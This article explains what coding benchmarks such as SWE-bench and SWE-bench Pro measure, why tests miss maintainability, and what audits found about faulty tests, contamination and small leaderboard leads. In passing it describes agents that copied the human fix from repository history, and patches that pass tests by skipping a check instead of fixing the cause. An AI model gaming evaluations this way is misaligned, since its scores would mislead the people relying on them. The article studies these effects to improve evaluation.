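# Do coding benchmarks measure maintainability? What test scores show about real software engineering work

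## What coding benchmarks score, and what makes code maintainable

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. AI companies publish their scores when they release new language models, and customers and researchers use the scores to compare models and judge how fast the field is improving. The best-known benchmarks take their tasks from real software projects. A coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, attempts each task. A grading program then runs tests on the result, which are short pieces of code that call the software with chosen inputs and check the outputs.

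Professional developers want more from code than correct output. Software often stays in use for years, and other people have to read it, correct it and add to it. Code is maintainable if it makes this work easy. Tests don't directly measure maintainability, so it is unclear how much a company can infer from a high benchmark score about the code it would get.

### How a repository benchmark works

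*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that many later ones follow ("SWE" is short for software engineering). It draws on public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a written note called an issue. Someone writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for what goes into the code, review the pull request and merge it if they are satisfied. A careful contributor includes new tests that demonstrate the fix.

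SWE-bench collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then it ran the new tests before and after each human fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

A task from sympy, a Python library for algebra, shows how scoring works. A user had reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives the text of the report and a copy of the whole codebase from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests or the human solution, called the reference patch. It can search the files, reproduce the crash and edit any file, and then it submits a patch.

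The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. In the sympy case, the original developer had added one such test, which checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the exact input in the report. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and must still pass, to catch regressions (changes that break something that used to work). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the source of this example, explains that a patch must pass every test in both groups. A patch that fails a single test therefore gets the same mark as no patch at all, and one that passes them all gets full marks however it is written. The main reported score is the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks with a passing mark.

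The number of tests per task varies widely. The average is about 121, of which about 9 are fail-to-pass, but a few tasks with enormous test files raise the second average. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, then, whether the problem counts as fixed depends on a single test.

A model cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies tools, instructions and limits on time or cost. The 2023 experiments used hardly any harness. The researchers put the issue and some relevant files into the model's input and asked for a patch in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks that way. Agents that explore the code themselves came later, and much of the rise in scores came with them.

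### From single functions to patches across several files

Before benchmarks used tests, researchers scored machine-written code mainly by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This worked poorly because very different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that wrong programs often scored higher on this measure than correct ones. It proposed running the code against tests instead, partly because human developers also judge code this way. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, all written by hand so that models could not have copied the answers from GitHub. Each problem gives the name of one Python function and a short description of what it should do, such as return a list with every number increased by 1. Problems have 7.7 tests each on average.

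The same paper popularised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c out of n sampled attempts pass, the estimate for a problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a single attempt, this is c/n. OpenAI's early Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Resolve rates on the later benchmarks normally count only the first attempt.

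Human practice only partly supports judging code by tests. Developers do require new code to pass tests, but in a project with maintainers, the maintainers then review it. SWE-bench includes the tests but not the review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this gap by having maintainers review patches.

SWE-bench did add scale. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and an agent has to find the few dozen that matter. Some of the tasks turned out to be unfair or unclear, so in 2024 OpenAI paid for 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, and 500 of those that passed became SWE-bench Verified. This version was the one companies quoted scores on for the next year and a half.

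The tasks in Verified are small. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the screeners expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. They expected only three to take more than four hours. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain attribute this partly to how the tasks were selected, since merged pull requests that also add tests tend to be small, isolated repairs, and screening for clear descriptions removes the less clear requests that take up much of an engineer's time.

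Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2025) tried to correct this in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They excluded all trivial edits and drew tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones, and 276 come from startups' private code.

| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Kind of task | Size of reference solution |
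|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | 164 | Write one Python function from a description | One function |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | Resolve an issue in one of 12 Python projects | Mean 33 lines, 1.7 files |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 500 | Screened subset of SWE-bench, mostly short bug fixes | Mean 11 lines, median 4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | 1,865 | Longer fixes and new features in 41 projects | Mean 107 lines, median 55, 4.1 files |

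The medians in the table, and the mean for Verified, come from *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, a survey of the field by Raykar, a software developer. Raykar also reproduces a complete Pro task, about a web forum that mishandles the confirmation of email addresses. Twelve requirements follow the issue description. They specify the names of functions to create, the order in which a lookup should try its sources, and the library call to use for one of the databases. Deng and colleagues added such lists so that a correct solution would not fail merely for choosing a different function name. But this means that the people who wrote the task made many of the design decisions in advance, and maintainability comes largely from design decisions.

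OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for both benchmarks because of faults in their tasks and tests. It withdrew support for Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and for Pro a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

### What maintainability means

The usual definition of maintainability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for the quality of software and related products. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides quality into nine characteristics. Maintainability is one of them, and functional correctness, the capability to give accurate results, falls under another. The 2023 edition, as reproduced by the software architecture reference site arc42, defines maintainability as the degree to which the intended maintainers can modify a product effectively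 and efficiently. Modification covers corrections, improvements, and adaptation to new requirements or a new environment.

The standard splits maintainability into five parts. *Maintainability*, a page on the ISO 25000 series of standards, gives definitions that come down to this:

- Modularity: the program consists of separate components, and a change to one has little effect on the rest.
- Reusability: a component can serve in more than one system, or in building something else.
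- Analysability: a developer can work out what a change would affect, why something fails, and which parts to alter.
- Modifiability: a developer can change the program without introducing defects or making it worse.
- Testability: a developer can set criteria for correct behaviour and check whether the program meets them.

A program's output doesn't show whether its code is maintainable. O'Reilly's *What is maintainability?* describes two hypothetical systems that compute the same results from the same inputs, although one has code that is easy to modify and the other has code that is nearly impossible to understand.

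Maintainability also has no natural unit. Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2020), in *Maintainability*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, measure it as the amount of work needed to modify, test and maintain software when circumstances change. They add that this amount may depend on the skill and knowledge of whoever does the work. It also depends on which changes are needed. Calling code maintainable is in effect a forecast of future work, which partly explains why benchmark builders preferred tests.

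Technical debt is developers' term for the extra future work that a quick or poor design choice creates. The team gets its feature sooner, but every later change that touches the weak spot takes more effort until someone fixes the design by refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), a paper on setting targets for maintainability, describes how market pressure typically leaves little room for refactoring, so code quality declines. It also cites survey research in which bad code was a leading cause of unhappiness among developers.

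Maintenance is commonly estimated to take 60% to 80% of the cost of software over its lifetime. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure from "classic literature" and does not measure costs itself. The figure is decades old and predates coding agents. It also depends on what a company books as maintenance. Kazman and colleagues point out that people can label the same change differently according to their intention. A new feature in a ten-year-old product, for example, could be booked as maintenance or as new development. It seems safe to say that maintenance is a large expense, but not to rely on the exact percentage or apply it to agent-written code without new data.

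### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose a small online shop adds sales tax to its invoices with this code:

```python
VAT = {"DE": 19, "FR": 20}      # percent, by country

def vat_rate(country):
    return VAT.get(country, 20)  # 20 if the country is not listed

def invoice_total(net, country):
    return net * (100 + vat_rate(country)) / 100
```

In one issue, an order of 100 euros to Norway comes to 120, but it should come to 125 because the Norwegian tax rate is 25%. The fail-to-pass test checks that `invoice_total(100, "NO")` equals 125. A pass-to-pass test checks that the same order to Germany still comes to 119.

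One agent hard-codes the exception where the symptom appeared:

```python
def invoice_total(net, country):
    if country == "NO":
        return net * 125 / 100
    return net * (100 + vat_rate(country)) / 100
```

Another agent extends the existing design by adding Norway to the table:

```python
VAT = {"DE": 19, "FR": 20, "NO": 25}
```

Both patches pass. At this point, the two versions of the shop produce the same invoice for every possible order, so no additional invoice test could distinguish them.

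A month later, a second request arrives to refund customers who return goods the full amount they paid, including tax. If the Norwegian rate is in the table, this takes one short function that calls `vat_rate`, and the refund is correct for Norway even if the programmer never considers Norway. If the rate was hard-coded in `invoice_total` instead, the same function refunds 120 euros to a customer who paid 125, and the existing tests still pass because none of them covers refunds. Whoever writes the refund code has to discover the exception in `invoice_total` and then either copy it or remove it. Copying it is quick, but any later change to the Norwegian rate will need edits in two places, and in three once somebody adds a yearly tax report. Removing it means moving the 25 into the table, deleting the exception and checking the invoices again before starting on refunds, which amounts to redoing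 the first job.

This example involves most of the five parts of the definition. A developer who reads `vat_rate` to learn what Norwegians pay gets the wrong answer (analysability), cannot safely use the function in new code (reusability), and introduces a defect by making an ordinary change (modifiability). Discovering the problem takes seconds in a program of a dozen lines, but it can be most of the work in a codebase of 438,000 lines.

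The better patch here is also the shorter one, so length is no guide to quality. The hard-coded patch does no harm if the shop never changes its tax code again. Chen, Xu and colleagues make the point more generally in arguing for a different kind of benchmark. They say that a brittle fix and an extensible one can pass the same tests, and that the difference shows only when new requirements arrive.

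### What a score is evidence for

A test score is direct evidence only of how the patched program behaved on the tested inputs. In the sympy task, an agent could in principle have written a line that recognised the one expression in the bug report and returned the expected answer, and the patch would have passed the new check. Few patches are written this way, so it is usually reasonable to infer that a passing patch also works on similar inputs. Inferring that its code is maintainable requires a further assumption, that agents which get the behaviour right also tend to structure their code well.

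The assumption has some basis, since both skills draw on an understanding of the codebase. Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, accepts that a model that does well on SWE-bench may also write clear, secure and efficient code, but argues that this shouldn't be taken for granted. The SWE-bench paper itself warns that tests alone are insufficient. It examined 11 patches and found that the models solved the stated problem in a "greedy" way, with little regard for the project's style or conventions, whereas many of the human patches made structural improvements that prevented future problems. Eleven patches from 2023 models are very little evidence about the agents of 2026, but they do show that the gap was visible from the start.

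How much the gap matters depends on what someone concludes from a score, and people often conflate three conclusions. The first is about level: an agent that scores 80% can do about 80% of this kind of work. The second is about ranking, and requires only that the higher-scoring model is better. The third is about the rate of progress: ability has grown as fast as scores have.

A benchmark that ignores maintainability can overstate how many of a model's patches are usable and still rank models correctly, provided maintainers would reject about the same share of each model's passing patches. In a hypothetical example, last year's model passes 60% of the tasks and this year's passes 80%. If maintainers would reject half of the passing patches from either model, the usable shares are 30% and 40%. Both scores were far too high, but the ranking and the relative gain of one third are unchanged.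 If maintainers would instead reject 40% of the older model's passing patches and 60% of the newer one's, the usable shares are 36% and 32%, which is a small decline. Only measurement can show whether rejection rates are similar across models.

All three conclusions are fragile even when they concern only whether code passes tests. For example, a model's level of performance can depend heavily on the harness: OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's scores on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% across harnesses.

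Rankings can also depend on the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, ran models from several companies in the same fairly minimal harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the developers' own reported scores, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. Neither comparison is a mistake, since the first holds the harness constant and the second tests each model in a setup its developer chose, which may be closer to what a customer would use.

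OpenAI reports that the best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Over six months ending in February 2026, the best scores on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so anyone looking at Verified alone would have thought progress was stalling. But the size of the rise on Pro depends on the starting point. The results table in Deng and colleagues' paper, for models of about September 2025, already has a best score of 43.6%, nearly double OpenAI's starting figure. Measured from there, the rise is 37 points instead of 57. That is still very fast, though some of the 57-point rise probably reflects changes in how people ran the models.

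## Audits of the tests: correct work rejected, wrong work accepted, answers already known

Some of the error in a benchmark score comes from the benchmark itself. A test can fail a correct patch, which lowers the score, or pass a wrong one, which raises it. The answer may also have been in the model's training data, which raises the score even if the tests are sound. Most audits cover only one of these errors, and some auditors deliberately pick tasks where they expect to find it. A figure such as "59% of tasks are flawed" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks were audited.

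### Correct work rejected

The developer who wrote a task's tests knew what the fix looked like and only had to show that it worked. An agent has to pass the same tests without having seen the fix.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It chose these tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

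The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, because they required an implementation detail that isn't in the task description. One of these tasks involves pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which record what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation` for part of the work, and the tests import that function by name. If an agent produces perfect diagrams but gives its function another name, the import fails before any check runs.

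Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked behaviour the description didn't specify. For example, one pull request to the sympy library fixed three separate problems in a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark's description includes only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

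The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which o3 often failed. Models tend to fail tasks with unfair tests, so such a sample will contain unusually many of them, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also cautions. If the other 362 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%, which is best read as a minimum. The audit could reveal little about tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass those tasks and the sample would include few of them.

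*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates the share of overspecified tasks in the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests of each task and asked whether the tests would pass every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write from the description. They called a task overspecified only if both models answered no. They first tried the method on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and agent results had marked as unfair or fine. The method flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fine ones.

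Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests require the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the tests.

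The 30 best submissions to Verified resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Either unfair tests or difficult tasks would produce a gap like this. To separate the two, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged tests. They checked that the unfixed code still failed the loosened tests and that the reference patch passed them. Then they regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

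Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two original judges, so the second experiment is not fully independent of the first. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their result as an upper bound. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

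### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up Verified in February 2026, it advised other companies to report scores on SWE-bench Pro. Five months later it published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then reviewed the flagged tasks by inspecting the codebase and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

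This figure does apply to the whole public set, because the filter covered every task. It may still be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The engineers could also see the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have brought the two counts closer.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests are what the earlier audit called narrow tests. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, a category that largely matches the earlier audit's wide tests. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little of what the description asks for, so an incomplete patch can pass. Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review, the largest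 difference between the two reviews.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 of 731. If models failed all 200 tasks in the lower count, the highest possible score would be 531, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It may have passed them because the tests were lenient, or because it guessed an unstated detail or remembered the answer. The 30% therefore doesn't simply represent points that models unfairly lost.

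Pro's builders addressed narrow tests by giving the agent a list of what the tests require, but such a list can give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measures how much information an agent needs by counting the names shared by the solution and its tests in 131 Pro tasks where the reference patch introduces new names. The average was only 1.2 names per task, while hints written in imitation of Pro's method disclosed 17.2.

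For a task that adds language detection to Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the short hint gives the new function's name, location and inputs. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also gives the system command to run, the languages to prefer and the error to raise. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 91 of the 131 tasks when given only the names that the tests need, and between 92 and 95 when given longer lists of names in the same brief format. The experiment ran each task only once per setting, so a difference of one to four tasks could easily be chance. The result suggests that a benchmark can be fair to agents by giving them the names its tests need, without making so many of the design decisions for them.

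### Wrong work accepted

A test written for one fix can also miss errors in another. For example, an issue in seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, asked for its curve-fitting function, `PolyFit`, to handle missing values in the inputs x and y. In the original test, x and y are always missing from the same rows. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes because the lengths match in the test. With real data, where often only one value in a pair is missing, the function stops with an error.

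In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found wrong patches that had passed the original tests by having a language model write more tests. They ran each new test on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, an older subset of 300 tasks. Some tasks were in both subsets, so the total was 36.

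They also found faults in the program that reads the test results. SWE-bench runs the tests, saves the printed output and searches it for the name of each test and the word "ok". When a test printed its name on one line and a description on the next, the program mistook the description for the name. In one Django task, the program searched for a test called "Regression for #9362". Such errors affected the records of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, though most of the errors didn't change any scores.

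With both kinds of correction, 345 patches that had counted as passing turned out to be wrong, 169 of them on Verified. The agents were those on the leaderboard in December 2024, when the best score on Verified was 55%, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The corrections lowered that score by only 1.4 points, to 53.6%. The method can find a weak test only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it and the language model generates an input that exposes the error.

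*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied three agents of the same period. To save time, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing test files on the patches that had passed, and 7.8% failed. These patches had broken something that the project's developers already tested for.

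For their second check, the researchers had a language model compare each agent's patch with the reference patch and write tests that one would pass and the other fail. This revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. Some differences may be acceptable, because an issue can leave several behaviours open, so the researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Extrapolating to all passing patches gives an error rate of about 11%, which means the agents' resolve rates were about six points too high.

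In one of the wrong patches, an agent passed the test without fixing the cause of the problem. In sympy, creating a point with a certain setting switched off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even for real coordinates, because the check for imaginary numbers gave the wrong answer under that setting. The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off. This removed the error but also let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates, which a maintainer would have to discover later.

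Many wrong patches from more recent agents also pass the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened Verified's tests and applied them to the 30 best submissions. They first wrote tests for code that the patches affected but the old tests never ran. They then had a language model write deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed, and tests that caught the faults. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

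This estimate depends on what counts as wrong. In Yu, Cao and colleagues' first example, the issue asks Django to pass a database password to another program by a different route. The reference patch also converts the password to text, which matters if someone has entered it as a number. The new test tries such a password, and 25 patches that had passed now fail. Those patches would crash on a numeric password, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue that the new test is narrow in the same way as the pylint test. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by having a model find and rewrite tests that were too closely tied to the reference patch, but this example suggests that some disputable cases remained.

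*TestJack* (2026) also writes extra tests for patches that have passed, but it sets aside a requirement as ambiguous if the task description doesn't state it and most of the successful models ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, have descriptions that leave out something a stricter test could demand. Adding strict tests to those tasks without also rewriting the descriptions would reduce the amount of wrong work accepted but cause correct work to be rejected.

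The two largest corrections to Verified move scores in opposite directions. Stronger tests lower the scores of the top 30 submissions by 14.6 points on average, while loosening the overspecified tests raises them by a median of at most 9 points. These opposite effects don't make the published scores accurate, because the corrections apply to different tasks and help or hurt different agents. Either correction alone changes the rank of nearly every submission, which makes it hard to compare models that are a few points apart.

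### Answers already known

The human-written fixes for SWE-bench tasks have been online for years. AI companies train their models on large amounts of public code, so the training data may include a task's solution, the discussion around it or the release notes, a problem researchers call contamination.

OpenAI first suspected that models had seen the answers in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled a setting of that name from about version 4.1 of Django and decided to add it.

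To find out how common prior knowledge of the solutions was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw them out, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much of the solution the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the solution away itself.

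All three models had memorized some of the answers. Given part of one sentence from a task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of the reference patch for a Django login function. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for a task in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a code comment there word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of another Django task and reproduced details of the description and the exact pattern that the fix uses to check usernames.

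These transcripts show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published selected examples and no rate for the whole benchmark. A model that can recite a fix under determined questioning may not use it when working on the task normally, or might have solved the task without it. Still, OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to succeed, because they had information needed to pass the underspecified tests.

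*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested whether models could name the file that contained a bug from the text of the issue alone, without seeing the project. They were right up to 76% of the time on Verified and at most 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Part of this gap may reflect general familiarity with famous projects, since a programmer who knows Django well could also guess many of its file names. But that familiarity would also make a model's score on Verified a poor guide to its performance on a company's private code.

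Contamination appears to be less severe on Pro, where the same probes found fewer and milder cases and no model could recite a complete reference patch. However, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported its Pro score with a warning about memorisation. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 likewise reported scores on Verified and Pro, with a footnote saying that its screens had flagged some problems in both.

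An agent can also find the answer while it is working. Programmers store a project together with the history of its changes, and if the benchmark's copy includes changes made after the issue was reported, the human fix is among them. Some agents searched this history and took the fix from it. This is relatively easy to prevent, because a benchmark builder can delete the later history before the agent starts, but can't easily remove a fix from a model that has already trained on it.

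### Repairs and audit trails

Several benchmark builders have also repaired faults that audits found. Terminal-Bench, whose tasks agents complete by typing commands, published a revised version in 2026. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports the pass rate for each changed task, averaged over all agents. The rate rose from 5% to 80% on a task that requires one file to work as a program in both C and Python, and fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on a task about correcting a document's layout. The old version of the layout task had set up its files incorrectly, so the grading program had no right answer to compare with and accepted wrong ones.

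*Longtail-SWE* (2026), which describes a benchmark for less common programming languages, also reports corrections to tests that rejected correct work and tests that accepted wrong work. One task asks for a program to accept a second format for a piece of text, but the tests also required it to convert the old format. Three patches by Claude Opus passed once that requirement was removed. Another task asks for the removal of a certain kind of code from error types throughout a large codebase. A patch that missed some of those types passed the original tests, which checked only five of them, but fails the repaired tests.

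The most thorough repair so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging every fault that an automated audit had flagged in the public Pro tasks. They checked each repair with a new solution written without sight of the original. The cleaned set has 642 tasks, 89 fewer than the original public set, and comes with a set of 51 hard tasks.

Such repairs matter more as agents improve, because faulty tasks then cause a growing share of the remaining failures, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* notes. But repairing the tests cannot undo contamination, since the original fixes are still public. A high score on the repaired version may reflect skill at this kind of work, memory of the fixes, or both.

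Repairs also don't help a buyer who sees only a single percentage in an advertisement. In an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail. It would record how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, list the names and other details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit, describe the precautions against leaked answers, and state how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a separate score for that part.

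OpenAI's audits do not meet this standard. The company published its overall findings but did not list the tasks it had judged broken, so others cannot recalculate their scores without those tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to the private benchmarks that companies increasingly quote. For example, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE test without disclosing the tasks or how they were checked.

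The proposal looks practical. The 404 hours spent on Pro V2 average about 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks, and language models now do much of the searching. However, a public list of what the hidden tests require could end up in the next model's training data and contaminate the benchmark. A benchmark builder who wants to keep the tests secret could publish the number of faulty tasks and the score with those tasks excluded, and give the full list only to outside auditors.

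## How much a lead of a few points can show

Even with perfect tests, a benchmark score is only an estimate, because the tasks are a sample of the work an agent might face and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. A lead of two points may come from the choice of tasks, luck in a single run, or a better harness. If a lead doesn't establish which agent is better at passing tests, it can't show which one writes more maintainable code either.

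### The error on a single score

If an agent resolves a share p of n tasks drawn independently from a large pool, the standard error of its resolve rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the measured score typically lies from the score on the whole pool. For 80% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so at the same score a benchmark with 100 tasks has an interval of nearly 8 points either way.

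Tasks from the same project are not quite independent. An agent that knows Django well has an advantage on every Django task, and nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. Suppose 250 of 500 tasks come from one project and the outcomes on any two of those 250 have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the score then grows by a factor of 1 + 0.01 × 250 × 249/500, or about 2.2, and the interval widens from ±3.5 points to ±5.3 points.

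Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a standard reference on these methods, gives formulas for such clustered standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones, but those clusters were repeated answers to the same question, so the difference for SWE-bench could be much smaller. The adjustment matters only to readers who want to generalise beyond the benchmark's 12 projects, as most companies with their own code do.

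### Comparing two agents task by task

Two agents on one leaderboard have attempted the same tasks, so it makes sense to compare them task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help show which agent is better. Suppose agent A resolves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B resolves 390. They differ on 60 tasks, of which A alone passes 35 and B alone passes 25. A's lead is 10 tasks, or 2 points. Its standard error is √(60 − 10²/500) = 7.7 tasks, or 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +5 points, which includes zero. If the agents were equally good, each of the 60 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would occur about one time in four.

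Pairing the results by task narrows the interval, which would be 5 points either way if the two scores were treated as separate samples. As a rule of thumb, a lead is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96√d tasks, where d is the number of tasks on which the agents differ. With 60 such tasks, the lead has to be more than 15 tasks, or 3 points. At the same rate of disagreement, a benchmark would need about 1,150 tasks for a 2-point lead to be significant.

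Leads on real leaderboards are weaker evidence than the one in this example. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested each pair of neighbours in the top 30 on Verified, using the published task-by-task results. The median pair differed on 61 tasks, but the median lead was one task. None of the 29 pairs had a statistically significant lead. Among the top ten pairs, excluding two exact ties, a typical lead would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to become significant.

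These submissions date from 2023 to 2025. A lead that isn't significant doesn't prove that two agents are equal, but the test can detect large differences. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, agents scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the test found a significant difference in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

On Verified, the ten best agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks can distinguish them. Dropping the tasks on which the leaders agree makes leads look bigger without making them more reliable. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents on the tasks that still divided the top 20, the spread between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But no neighbouring pair became separable, because the dropped tasks had no effect on the paired test to begin with.

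In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) similarly found no significant difference between any of the 45 possible pairs within the top ten on either Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0. After allowing for the many comparisons, their test on Verified has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6.3 points, but the whole top ten fits within 3.6 points.

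### Luck in a single run

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, ten times per configuration, on all 500 Verified tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. One model's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Setting the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in a model's choice of words, did not remove the variation. Anyone who reports the best of several runs can therefore gain a point or two without improving the agent.

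Newer models also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web application benchmark scored from 0 to 1, repeated its evaluation three times for several commercial models. The standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8.

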